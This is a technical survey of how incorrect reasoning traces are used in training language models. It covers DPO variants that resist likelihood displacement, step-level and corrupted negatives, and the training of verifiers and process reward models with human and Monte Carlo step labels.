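REDI raised the average from 45.8 to 49.5 when it started from a stronger model trained with five passes of imitation, by which point further imitation had stopped helping. DeepSeek's own distilled model of the same size, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 48.6. REDI also improved two larger models, raising Llama-3.2-3B from 28.0 to 32.9 and Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 62.5 to 65.1.

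Most of the benefit came from using wrong traces, and REDI's loss added only a little. Carefully tuned DPO gained 5.3 points over the first stage, and REDI gained another 1.1, with standard errors of 0.3 to 0.4 on the averages. Each score comes from the best checkpoint of its run, so the scores don't show any later collapse. For these small models, the practical danger of wrong traces was unstable training, and a developer could avoid much of it by tuning the learning rate and stopping in time.

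REDI does not prevent displacement either. In its best run, the chosen and rejected traces both became steadily less likely while accuracy rose, and Xu and colleagues describe the fall as benign. The chosen trace can still become less likely under the gradient condition because, ignoring the division by length, the change in its likelihood is now proportional to $\|g_c\|^2 - \alpha\langle g_c, g_r\rangle$. With the earlier gradients and $\alpha = 0.8$, this equals 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so the likelihood still falls, but more slowly than with equal weights, which gave −1.

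*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits DPO's gradient into a part that raises the probability of chosen responses and a part that lowers the probability of rejected ones. The negative part had no clear effect on the model's final results on data like its training set, but it did affect results on other data later in training. The paper suggests that this effect may help DPO generalise better than imitation.

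### Losses that resist displacement

Other methods aim to prevent the fall itself. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a term that keeps the total probability of the two responses roughly constant, so that any probability the rejected response loses goes to the chosen one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) deals with pairs whose responses are too similar to train on directly. Its method makes small changes to the model and favours those that make the chosen response in these pairs more likely and the rejected one less likely.

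Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, look for the cause in the penalty for drifting from the reference model. DPO's derivation applies this penalty to every possible response. They prove that the same loss results if the penalty covers only the responses in the training data, which leaves all the others free to gain probability. Let $t$ be a response's probability divided by its reference probability. The usual penalty is based on $f(t) = t \log t$, whose lowest point is at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. Under the restricted penalty, the best solution cuts every training response, chosen or rejected, to at most 37% of its reference probability, provided that some response outside the data has at least as high a reward. Avoiding this requires a function whose lowest point is at 1 or above, but they have not shown that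 this condition is sufficient.

Their loss, SquaredPO, uses $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$. In effect, it divides DPO's $\beta$ by $t$ for each response. If $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen response is unchanged and the rejected one has become 20 times less likely, the margin is about 0.3 in DPO but 6 in SquaredPO. At a margin of 6 the loss is already close to zero, so further training does little to push the rejected response down.

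They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and tracked the likelihood of each chosen response over four passes through the data. Under DPO, 99.63% of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first pass kept becoming less likely in every later pass. Under SquaredPO, only 4.21% did. A GPT-4 judge compared the summaries with those of the original model. DPO's win rate fell from 51.8% after one pass to 34.7% after four, while SquaredPO's went from 50.8% to 51.0%.

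SquaredPO prevented the damage from long training, but its summaries were hardly better than those of the untrained model. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings without tuning them for their own loss, so tuning might improve its results. Their other tests were general chat benchmarks, so the effect on reasoning remains unclear. In REDI's best run, accuracy rose while the chosen traces became less likely. A loss that keeps the probability of those traces from falling might therefore prevent a collapse but also give up part of the gain.

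## Which wrong traces make good negatives

Most of these remedies change the loss and keep the same training pairs. A developer can also choose the pairs more carefully, because wrong traces differ in where they go wrong and how convincing they are. The muddled bakery trace, for example, looks so unlike a correct solution that a model could learn to avoid it without getting better at multiplication.

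Negatives come from four main sources. The examples below are invented steps for the bakery problem, with its 4 trays of 12 rolls.

| Source | Method | Possible wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own failures | Sample solutions and keep the wrong ones | 4 × 12 = 44 rolls baked. |
| A weaker model | Have a smaller model write the next step | The baker has 4 + 12 rolls. |
| Corruption | Alter a correct step | 7 × 30 = 91 rolls baked. |
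| Plausible errors | Train a model to write convincing wrong solutions | A baker's dozen is 13, so 4 × 13 = 52 rolls baked. |

The evidence favours negatives that match the correct trace in style but differ in reasoning. There is weaker evidence that the error has to be subtle, and better negatives often improve results by only a point or two.

### Pairs that share their opening steps

Most wrong solutions begin correctly and go wrong partway through, as Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Step-DPO*. Rejecting the whole solution therefore also penalises valid steps. Their method pairs single steps instead. GPT-4 or a person finds the first wrong step in each of the model's wrong solutions, and that becomes the rejected step. The model then generates several continuations from the correct steps before the error, and a correct next step from these becomes the chosen one. In the bakery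 problem, after "There are 4 trays. Each tray holds 12 rolls", the chosen step would be 4 × 12 = 48 and the rejected step 4 × 12 = 44.

The shared opening drops out of the DPO loss. Call the opening $s$ and the two continuations $u_c$ and $u_r$. The probability of a trace is the probability of its opening times the probability of the continuation given that opening, so its log-ratio is a sum:

$$\rho(s, u_c) = \rho(s) + \rho(u_c \mid s), \qquad \rho(s, u_r) = \rho(s) + \rho(u_r \mid s).$$

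Subtracting one from the other removes $\rho(s)$:

$$\beta\,[\rho(s,u_c) - \rho(s,u_r)] = \beta\,[\rho(u_c \mid s) - \rho(u_r \mid s)].$$

If the shared opening has a log-ratio of −2 and the two continuations have +1 and −4, the whole traces have −1 and −6. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 0.5 whether or not the opening is included.

When two traces begin with exactly the same text, that text cancels out of the ordinary DPO loss. *Step-Controlled DPO* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applies the loss only to the steps after the shared opening, but applying it to the full traces would give the same value and gradient. The benefit therefore comes from building pairs that share an opening. Two solutions that a model samples separately usually diverge within a few words. For example, one might start "There are 4 trays" and the other "The baker uses 4 trays". After that, nothing cancels, and DPO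 penalises every later step of the rejected trace, including any valid ones.

Unless training masks the opening, the cancellation fails when a loss gives the two halves different weights, as REDI does, or divides each by its own length. Even when the cancellation holds, the loss doesn't penalize a drop in the opening's probability. In the example above, the opening has become about 7.4 times less likely than under the reference model without raising the loss. Training on the continuations can still change the opening's probability, because the same parameters produce both.

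Lai and colleagues needed only about 10,000 pairs and fewer than 500 training steps to raise accuracy on MATH by nearly 3% in models with over 70 billion parameters. Their best model, based on Qwen2-72B-Instruct, reached 70.8% on MATH. They found that chosen reasoning steps worked better when they came from the model itself than when they were written by people or by GPT-4.

Step-Controlled DPO avoids searching for the first error. It takes a correct solution, cuts it after a random step and has the model continue from there at a raised temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. The temperature starts at 1.1 and rises by 0.05 per step to at most 1.4, because a constantly high temperature produced garbled text. The first continuation to reach a wrong answer becomes the rejected half of the preference pair. It runs to the end of the solution, so it can still include valid steps,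 such as a correct subtraction after a wrong multiplication.

Lu and colleagues mixed these pairs with ordinary ones and compared the result with DPO on about the same number of ordinary pairs. All three models are versions of Mistral-7B already trained on worked solutions, and the scores are percentages.

| Model | Test | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Step-Controlled DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | GSM8K | 76.8 | 79.0 | 80.1 |
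| | MATH | 43.2 | 45.7 | 47.7 |
| MetaMath | GSM8K | 77.7 | 81.4 | 81.7 |
| | MATH | 28.2 | 29.0 | 29.3 |
| MathCoder | GSM8K | 78.1 | 78.3 | 80.4 |
| | MATH | 39.3 | 41.1 | 43.3 |

Training on the step-controlled pairs gave higher scores in every comparison, by 0.3 to 2.2 points. The lead for MathCoder is partly an artefact, because ordinary DPO did better with fewer pairs, scoring 79.2% on GSM8K and 42.9% on MATH. For MetaMath, the 0.3-point lead on GSM8K is a difference of four problems.

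Later papers keep this idea but find or score the steps differently. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) uses a process reward model to weight every step instead of only the first wrong one. *GPO* (2025) concentrates on critical steps. For one model, its DPO version beat ordinary DPO by 1 to 7 points on all seven reported scores. GPO's theoretical result is essentially the equivalence theorem of Setlur and colleagues.

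### Random digits and weaker models

In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) compared two easy ways to produce wrong steps. They trained Falcon2-11B, an open model, on preference pairs built from the human-written solutions to GSM8K's training problems. Each pair contained the correct next step and a wrong one, both following the same correct opening. For digit corruption, a program replaced each digit in the correct step with a random one and left the words unchanged. For weaker-model errors, Gemma-2B or Llama-7B wrote the next step. These models sometimes wrote a valid step, so the program scrambled the digits in their steps as well.

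The table gives accuracy in per cent on GSM8K, on AQuA (multiple-choice algebra problems) and on ARC (school science questions).

| Training | GSM8K | AQuA | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 31.5 | 76.1 |
| Imitation of the correct steps | 55.4 | 30.7 | 75.6 |
| DPO, digit corruption | 58.9 | 35.0 | 76.0 |
| DPO, digit corruption, three negatives per step | 59.3 | 33.1 | 76.8 |
| DPO, Gemma-2B | 53.7 | 29.9 | 75.9 |
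| DPO, Gemma-2B, three negatives per step | 51.4 | 35.0 | 76.5 |
| DPO, Llama-7B | 56.1 | 30.7 | 77.1 |
| DPO, digit corruption, trained on AQuA instead | 57.7 | 37.4 | 76.9 |

Lahlou and colleagues report relative gains over the untrained model of up to 8.47% on GSM8K and 18.73% on AQuA, or 4.6 and 5.9 percentage points. The GSM8K gain came from a run that used three corrupted versions of each step, and the AQuA gain came from a run that used AQuA's own training problems. AQuA's test set has 254 questions, so the gain there is 15 more correct answers.

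Negatives such as 7 × 30 = 91 worked best on mathematics, although no competent model would write that for this problem. All the negatives had scrambled digits, so the two sources differ mainly in their wording. A corrupted step differs from the correct one only in its numbers, while a step from Gemma-2B also differs in phrasing, so the model can reduce the loss by making Gemma's phrasing less likely without improving its arithmetic. *PORT* is therefore better evidence for matching the style of the correct and wrong steps than for or against using realistic mistakes. Falcon2-11B also solved barely half of GSM8K before training, and a stronger model would probably learn less from random digits.

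### Training a model to write convincing mistakes

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a model to produce wrong solutions that look right, which they call plausible negative samples. They argue that a model soon learns to avoid obvious errors, so further progress has to come from errors that are hard to tell from correct reasoning.

They first trained a reward model, based on Qwen3-4B, on pairs of right and wrong solutions, using the Bradley–Terry loss with an extra term that keeps the scores centred on zero. On pairs of solutions to MATH-500 problems, the model picked the right one 81.4% of the time, compared with 72.7% for GPT-4.1.

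They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by GRPO with a reversed reward:

$$r(y) = \begin{cases} 1 + \lambda_r\, r_{\text{rm}}(y) + \lambda_c\, r_{\text{cot}}(y) & \text{valid format, wrong answer}\\ \lambda_c\, r_{\text{cot}}(y) & \text{valid format, right answer}\\ -1 & \text{invalid format.}\end{cases}$$

Here $r_{\text{rm}}$ is the reward model's score, rounded to one of eleven levels and rescaled to between 0 and 1. $r_{\text{cot}}$, also between 0 and 1, is a second model's score for relevance, consistency, following instructions and clean text. Without the format rule, a model could be "wrong" on every problem by leaving out the final answer.

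If both weights are 0.5 and the judge scores every solution 10 out of 12, a wrong solution that the reward model rates at +3 receives about 1.88, a wrong one rated at −3 receives 1.45, and a right one receives 0.42. Early in training, the model therefore earns the most reward by producing wrong solutions. GRPO compares solutions within a group, so once nearly all of them are wrong, the remaining differences in reward come from how convincing they are.

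For DPO, Di and colleagues used traces from the finished model as the rejected examples and correct traces from the model being trained as the chosen ones. They trained three models this way, all of which had already undergone reinforcement learning with GRPO. They compared the method with DPO on wrong traces from ordinary sampling, DPO on negatives from a generator trained on a judge model's ratings, and imitation of wrong traces, as Tian and colleagues had proposed. The table gives their published averages over five mathematics tests, ARC and GPQA-Diamond.

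| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.28 | 29.01 | 19.70 |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 39.43 | 32.14 | 24.53 |
| RL, then imitation of wrong traces | 37.86 | 31.89 | 23.42 |
| RL, then DPO, ordinary wrong traces | 38.86 | 28.28 | 24.01 |
| RL, then DPO, judge-trained negatives | 38.69 | 31.98 | 22.46 |
| RL, then DPO, plausible negatives | 39.89 | 32.69 | 24.77 |

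Di and colleagues' results don't support their claim of an average improvement of 2.03% over models trained with reinforcement learning. The gains over reinforcement learning alone are 0.46, 0.55 and 0.24 points. The 2.03 figure matches the gap between plausible negatives and imitation of wrong traces on Qwen2.5-7B. They also calculated their averages by dividing the sum of seven scores by eight, so the correct averages are a seventh higher, though their order stays the same.

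Every simpler use of wrong traces left all three models scoring below their level after reinforcement learning. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average fell from 24.53 to 23.42 with imitation and to 22.46 with judge-trained negatives. Some of this drop may have little to do with reasoning. After DPO on ordinary wrong traces, the Llama model and the smaller Qwen model both scored 21.2% on GPQA-Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They may have stopped giving answers in a format the scoring program could read.

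It is less certain that plausibility caused the small advantage. The reward model scored the plausible negatives almost as highly as right solutions, but Di and colleagues had trained the generator to produce solutions that scored highly on that same reward model, so the scores could partly reflect the reward model's mistakes. They also used another model to classify the errors, which gives more independent evidence. The errors were mostly false facts, theorems and definitions in the plausible negatives, and mostly faulty logic in the ordinary ones.

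The most direct evidence comes from runs in which Di and colleagues removed parts of the generator's reward. They applied DPO to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without prior reinforcement learning. With negatives generated under the full reward, the model's mathematics average rose from 33.3% to 34.5%. Without the reward model's score, it fell to 32.3%. When the reward no longer required the generator to be wrong, so that some negatives could be correct solutions, it fell to 27.0%. Plausibility does seem to matter for this method, but reinforcement learning alone raised the same model's average to 38.0%, more than DPO did with the best negatives.

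### Near misses and displacement

A near miss shows the model where a solution fails, but Razin and colleagues found that training on pairs with similar hidden embeddings is also the most likely to make the chosen response less probable. The severity of this conflict depends on how the two traces are similar. Step-level pairs share their opening text, and digit-corrupted steps share their wording. Plausible negatives get reward-model scores similar to the chosen trace's, but they come from a separate generator and may have no sentences in common with it.

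A shared opening doesn't create the problem by itself. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the opening's log-probability, and $a$ and $b$ those of the chosen and rejected continuations. The opening's gradient appears in both halves of the pair and cancels, so a small DPO step moves the parameters in the direction $a - b$. The earlier condition for displacement then applies to the continuations alone, and the opening's log-probability changes in proportion to

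$$\langle g_s, a - b\rangle .$$

Whether the opening rises or falls depends on $g_s$. Step-level pairing thus removes the direct penalty on valid early steps, but the risk remains where the traces diverge, such as where one has 48 and the other has 44.

Similarity between pairs can matter too. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) took one gradient step on a single pair. This made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended, and also raised the probability of a response similar in meaning to the chosen one. After a step on a whole batch, many chosen responses became less likely, which they attribute partly to updates for one response affecting related ones. Selecting each pair well may therefore not be enough if the rejected response in one pair resembles the chosen response in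 another.

The accuracy results are more encouraging than this theory. *PORT*'s corrupted steps differ from the correct ones only in their digits, yet they improved the model on mathematics. In the studies above, step-level pairs did better than whole-trace pairs. Higher accuracy doesn't rule out displacement, as the REDI results showed, but the clearest harm from similar pairs, the fall in refusal rates, occurred outside mathematics.

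In general chat data, a small difference in score can mean that two responses are about equally good. The label on a near miss is usually clearer in mathematics, where a trace can be almost perfect and still be wrong. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) ranks pairs from UltraFeedback, a large chat data set, by the gap between their scores, and argues that the close pairs are still useful with suitable training.

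It is not yet clear whether there is a best distance between the right and wrong traces, or whether that distance shrinks as a model improves, because the experiments above change several properties of the wrong trace at once. *PORT* changes wording along with the source, and Di and colleagues change the source, the format and the type of error. A direct test would vary how close the wrong trace is to the right one while holding its length, format, style and source fixed, and would measure both accuracy and the total probability of right answers.

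### The chosen half of the pair

A developer with limited time might do better to improve the right traces. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the chosen response largely determines the result. If the chosen responses follow a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones an independent distribution $\pi_l$, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

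In an example with $\beta = 1$, the bakery problem has three possible answers, 18, 14 and 46, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The chosen responses give these answers with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. If the rejected responses give them with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the trained model answers 18 with a probability of 0.97. If the rejected probabilities of the two wrong answers are swapped, the model answers 18 with a probability of 0.96. The kind of error hardly matters here because the chosen responses seldom contain either wrong answer.

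However, the formula assumes unlimited data and does not cover a response that appears in neither half. Real training sets contain only a few of the possible wrong traces, so it still matters whether they include the ones the model tends to write.

To test the idea, Pan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback. For each prompt, they used a reward model to rank five responses from best to worst, then paired the responses in different ways. AlpacaEval measures the percentage of the trained model's chat replies that a judge model prefers to those of a reference model.

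| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 80.8 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 80.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 79.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 78.6 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |

For chat, the quality of the chosen response matters more than that of the rejected one. Changing the quality of the chosen response moves the AlpacaEval score by 10.7 points, compared with 2.9 for the rejected response. On GSM8K, the only mathematics test, both changes move the score by 1.8 points. The training data were general conversations rather than sets of right and wrong reasoning traces.

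Another of their experiments suggests that the source of the rejected response matters more than its quality. When they mixed in 10% of rejected responses from the model itself, AlpacaEval rose from 34.5% to 39.4% and GSM8K from 80.8% to 82.2%. With weaker chosen responses, the same change added only 1.9 and 0.7 points.

Pan and colleagues also prove that DPO comes close to plain imitation of the chosen responses when the rejected ones are fresh samples from the current model and $\beta$ is small. The main reason is that penalising a model's own random samples has no effect on average:

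$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0 .$$

In their experiments, DPO and imitation scored almost the same on GSM8K after training on UltraFeedback (79.7% and 79.5%).

This result doesn't carry over to negatives that have failed an answer check. If $P_{\text{wrong}}$ is the model's total probability of a wrong answer, the same average over wrong samples alone is

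$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta,\; y \text{ wrong}}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \frac{\nabla P_{\text{wrong}}}{P_{\text{wrong}}} = \nabla \log P_{\text{wrong}} .$$

Giving each of a model's own wrong traces the same penalty lowers the model's chance of being wrong, at least for small steps on fresh samples. Penalising traces from a weaker model or a corruption program is not guaranteed to have this effect. This is a good theoretical reason to prefer a model's own failures, although DPO does not fully meet these conditions because it weights pairs unequally and often reuses old samples.

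The style of the chosen response matters as well. *INSPIRE* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to judge mathematical statements by constructing examples and counterexamples. The model's F1 score, which measures how well it judges true and false statements, started at 39.1. DPO left the score unchanged when DeepSeek-R1 rewrote the reference solutions to supply the chosen responses, but raised it to 43.1 when the model read the same references and wrote the solutions in its own words. With the DeepSeek-R1 versions, the model learned to tell chosen from rejected responses almost immediately, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it was relying on style. A difference in phrasing may also have weakened the Gemma-2B negatives in *PORT*.

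The rejected responses still helped in these experiments. Imitating all the chosen responses brought the F1 score to 41.8, and DPO on the full pairs in one mixed run brought it to 42.7. Training in two stages, first on the use of examples and then on correctness, brought it to 45.9. Each result comes from a single run on 1,275 problems.

Lucky traces, which reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, are another weakness of the chosen half, and their frequency varies widely. Lu and colleagues inspected 87 solutions with correct answers and found errors in only 2 of 369 steps. These solutions used code for calculations, and the researchers had already discarded any that mentioned an error or an apology. Lucky traces were far more common in the small sample that Chandra and colleagues checked by hand.

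Some methods check the quality of the chosen response in each pair. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) discards pairs in which that response is poor, using general chat data. Wang and colleagues apply a stricter rule to mathematics. A judge model rates the reasoning in each solution from 0 to 3, and a solution rated 0 can't be the chosen response even if its answer is right. They also pair two solutions with right answers when one is better argued, and use the weaker one as the negative.

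DPO on answer correctness alone raised the F1 score only from 39.1 to 39.4, and the share of responses that used examples fell from 77.6% to 73.2%. The stage with the reasoning filter, run by itself, reached an F1 score of 40.3, and 77.9% of its responses used examples. That stage also ranks pairs differently and includes pairs in which both solutions are right, so even this small improvement can't be attributed to the filter alone.

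## What wrong traces teach reward models and verifiers

A verifier can't learn to judge from right traces alone. If every label $c$ in the verifier loss is 1, only the term $\log p_t$ remains, and the verifier minimises the loss by giving every solution a probability of 1. It would score the muddled bakery trace as highly as the clean one. Wrong traces penalise this strategy. If 60% of the training traces are right, the lowest loss a verifier can reach while ignoring the text is 0.673, by predicting 0.6 every time. To reduce the loss further, it has to find something in the text that separates right traces from wrong ones.

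A reward model or verifier trained on wrong traces may learn to detect length, hesitant wording or an implausible final answer instead of the error itself. The experiments below, mostly on mathematics with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, show that wrong traces can make a verifier good at choosing the best of several solutions but much less reliable at finding the step that went wrong.

### Early verifiers, 2021 to 2024

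Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced the GSM8K math problems and a verifier for them. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model to solve the problems, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the marks. At test time, the solver wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked one. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter solver with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter solver without one.

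Several of their results suggest that the verifier relied on coarse heuristics. The verifier didn't help when there were few training problems, which they attributed to overfitting to the correct answers. A small verifier paired with a large solver did much better than the reverse, which led them to suspect that the verifier was using such heuristics. Accuracy rose as the number of candidate solutions grew to 400, then fell. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier happens to score highly.

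*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared marking every step with marking only the answer. Human labellers read solutions to MATH problems and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. A process reward model based on GPT-4 was trained to predict the labels, and a solution's score was the product of its step probabilities. If the first three steps of the slip trace scored 0.98, 0.97 and 0.05, the product would be about 0.05, and no later step could raise it. The product slightly favours short solutions, since five steps at 0.98 give 0.90 and twenty give 0.67.

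The process reward model scored 78.2% on 500 MATH test problems when choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, well ahead of both an answer-trained verifier and a majority vote. On newer mathematics and science exams, with 100 solutions per question, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained verifier and 61.3% for the majority vote.

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on smaller models. They used their large process reward model instead of human labellers to label one set of solutions, both step by step and with a single label for whether every step was sound. They also labelled the solutions by checking only the final answer. Step labels worked best at every data size. The single soundness label also clearly beat the answer check, although neither shows where an error is. Step labels therefore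 seem to help both because they show where wrong traces fail and because they don't count a trace as a good example when it reaches the right answer through faulty steps.

Only 14.2% of the solutions in PRM800K end in the right answer, yet 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct. The researchers deliberately gave labellers mostly convincing wrong traces, ones that the current reward model scored highly, because the model must have misjudged at least one step in each. In the small-scale experiments, a training set with 80% convincing wrong traces was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as a random sample. That is a much larger benefit than Di and colleagues found from using plausible mistakes as negative examples when training a solver.

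The finished reward model still missed some convincing errors. One was in a solution to a problem where Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The solution counts 5 × 6 = 30 possible outcomes and 5 favourable ones, one for each colour, which gives 1/6. But Bob has two balls of the matching colour to choose from, so there are 10 favourable outcomes and the answer is 1/3.

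*V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan et al., 2024) extends STaR, which trains a solver on its own correct traces and discards the incorrect ones, by using the incorrect traces to help train a verifier. In each of three rounds, a Llama 2 or Code Llama solver samples 16 solutions per problem, and the next solver trains on all the correct solutions collected so far. The verifier then trains with DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions from every round. It scores a solution by the probability it assigns to the text.

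They measure success by best-of-$k$, the chance that the verifier's top choice among $k$ sampled solutions is right. Sort $N$ solutions from the highest score (rank 1) to the lowest, and let $c_j$ be 1 if the solution at rank $j$ is right and 0 otherwise. That solution is the top choice in $\binom{N-j}{k-1}$ of the possible samples of $k$, so

$$\text{best-of-}k = \sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j\,\binom{N-j}{k-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{k} .$$

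Suppose a verifier ranks four solutions, and from top to bottom they are wrong, right, right and wrong. Three of the six possible pairs include the top-ranked solution, so the verifier picks a wrong solution from each of them. It picks a right solution from each of the other three, so best-of-2 accuracy is 0.5.

V-STaR beat earlier methods by 6 to 17 percentage points in mathematics and by 4 to 12 in programming. Some of these comparisons favor V-STaR, because the methods without a verifier had one attempt while V-STaR chose among 64. But V-STaR also beat a single-round version that drew the same total number of samples. Later rounds sample from better solvers, whose mistakes are presumably harder to spot and more useful for training the verifier.

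DPO produced a better verifier than the ordinary verifier loss on the same data. On GSM8K, the verifier trained with the ordinary loss was poor at choosing among more than four candidate solutions. Hosseini and colleagues trained both verifiers with a small set of added weights instead of updating the whole model, so the gap might be smaller under full training.

The DPO verifier soon became worse at solving problems, even as it became better at choosing solutions. Likelihood displacement could produce both effects. When correct solutions become less likely, the model generates them less often, but it can still get better at telling them from incorrect ones if the likelihood of the incorrect ones falls further. A preference loss that makes a model worse at solving problems can therefore still be a good way to train a verifier.

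### Monte Carlo step labels

Human step labels are expensive, so later work mostly replaced the labellers with sampling. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) follows the method through three systems from 2024: Math-Shepherd, MiPS and OmegaPRM. In these systems, a model called the completer finishes the solution several times from a given step, as in Setlur and colleagues' work estimating step values to find where a solver's traces fail. The share of completions that reach the right answer is the step's Monte Carlo score. Most researchers convert this score to a hard label, which marks the step as sound if at least one completion succeeds.

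Labelling a ten-step trace with eight completions per step takes 80 completions. OmegaPRM reduces this number by using binary search to find the first error. It tests a step near the middle, then searches the later half if any completion succeeds and the earlier half if none does. In a 16-step trace, this takes four or five tests instead of up to 16.

The score measures whether the completer can still succeed, not whether the step is sound. Suppose a solution to the bakery problem contains the false product 4 × 12 = 44. A strong completer may correct this to 48 and reach the correct answer, 18, so the false step gets a positive label. A sound step in a hard problem can get a negative label because the completer is too weak to finish the solution.

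If a single completion succeeds with probability $r$, the chance that a step gets a positive hard label from $N$ completions is

$$P(\text{positive}) = 1 - (1-r)^N .$$

If the completer reaches the correct answer 20% of the time from a sound step, all eight completions fail with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17%, and the step is labelled as an error. If it reaches the correct answer 10% of the time from a flawed step, at least one of eight completions succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%, and the step is labelled as correct.

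| Labelling error | 8 completions | 16 completions |
|---|---|---|
| Sound step with 20% success, labelled flawed | 17% | 3% |
| Flawed step with 10% rescue, labelled sound | 57% | 81% |

Sampling more completions makes it less likely that a sound step is labeled wrong, but more likely that a flawed step is labeled correct. A stronger completer has the same trade-off because it reaches the correct answer more often from both kinds of step.

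*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared reward models trained on three kinds of label. On ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding errors, the model trained on human labels did best with the least data. The model trained on labels from a language model acting as judge came second, and the one trained on Monte Carlo labels came last despite having the largest dataset. The human labels covered only MATH problems, but the model trained on them generalized better to harder competition problems.

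### SCAN and noise-aware training

ProcessBench contains 3,400 traces in which people have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. A reward model has to find that step or report that the trace is sound. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed traces and on sound ones, so a model that approves everything scores 0. Without special training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct comes close to approving everything. On the MATH portion, it approves 96.8% of the sound traces but locates only 14.8% of the errors, for an F1 of 25.7.

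*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used these human marks to measure how noisy Monte Carlo labels are. The labels differed from the human marks on the first error in 51.8% of traces with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the completer, and in 56.2% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Labels that placed the error too early came mostly from problems the completer rarely solved. For the stronger Qwen model, labels that placed it too late came mostly from problems the model usually solved, as the rescue explanation predicts.

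Their method therefore starts by measuring how often the completer solves each problem from the beginning, which they call self-confidence. It keeps wrong traces only from problems with high self-confidence and estimates step scores for those. Right traces from such problems enter the training set as sound throughout, with no step check. The method also softens the labels of steps up to two places before the predicted first error, since the true error often lies there. If $c_t$ is the Monte Carlo score of step $t$ and $SC$ is the self-confidence on the problem, the softened label is

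$$\hat{y}_t = \min(c_t / SC,\; 1).$$

Suppose the completer solves a problem 75% of the time but succeeds in only three of eight attempts when continuing from a certain step. The softened label is 0.375 / 0.75 = 0.5, whereas a hard label would be 1. If the completer had solved the problem only 40% of the time, the softened label would be 0.94, because a weak completer's failures are poor evidence against a step. When Ding and colleagues applied the method to ProcessBench traces, the share of noisy labels fell to 29.4% for Qwen and 19.1% for Llama.

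Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, address the two labelling errors separately. They catch rescued steps by having a language model check whether each successful completion explicitly corrects the step in question. If it does, the completion counts as a failure for that step. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen completer, this raised agreement with human step labels from 61.0% to as much as 68.4%.

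Sound steps that the completer failed to finish are harder to recognise, because a failed completion contains no clear sign that the earlier step was valid. Xie and colleagues train the reward model, then replace any label that differs from the model's score by more than 0.3 with that score, so a step labelled 0 but scored 0.9 is relabelled 0.9. They then retrain the model and repeat the process with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.1. This works only if the model is right more often than the label when they disagree strongly. Otherwise, retraining would reinforce the model's mistakes.

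Two of their examples show the effect. In a base-3 subtraction problem, one step correctly converts 212 to 23 in base 10. The reward model trained on raw Monte Carlo labels scored this step 40.3 out of 100, while the final model scored it 89.1. In a problem about the prime factors of 10101, one step wrongly treats 481 (13 × 37) as prime. The raw-label model scored this step 88.9, while the final model scored it 35.8.

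The table gives average ProcessBench F1 scores for reward models with 7 billion parameters.

| Step labels used in training | F1 |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 28.9 |
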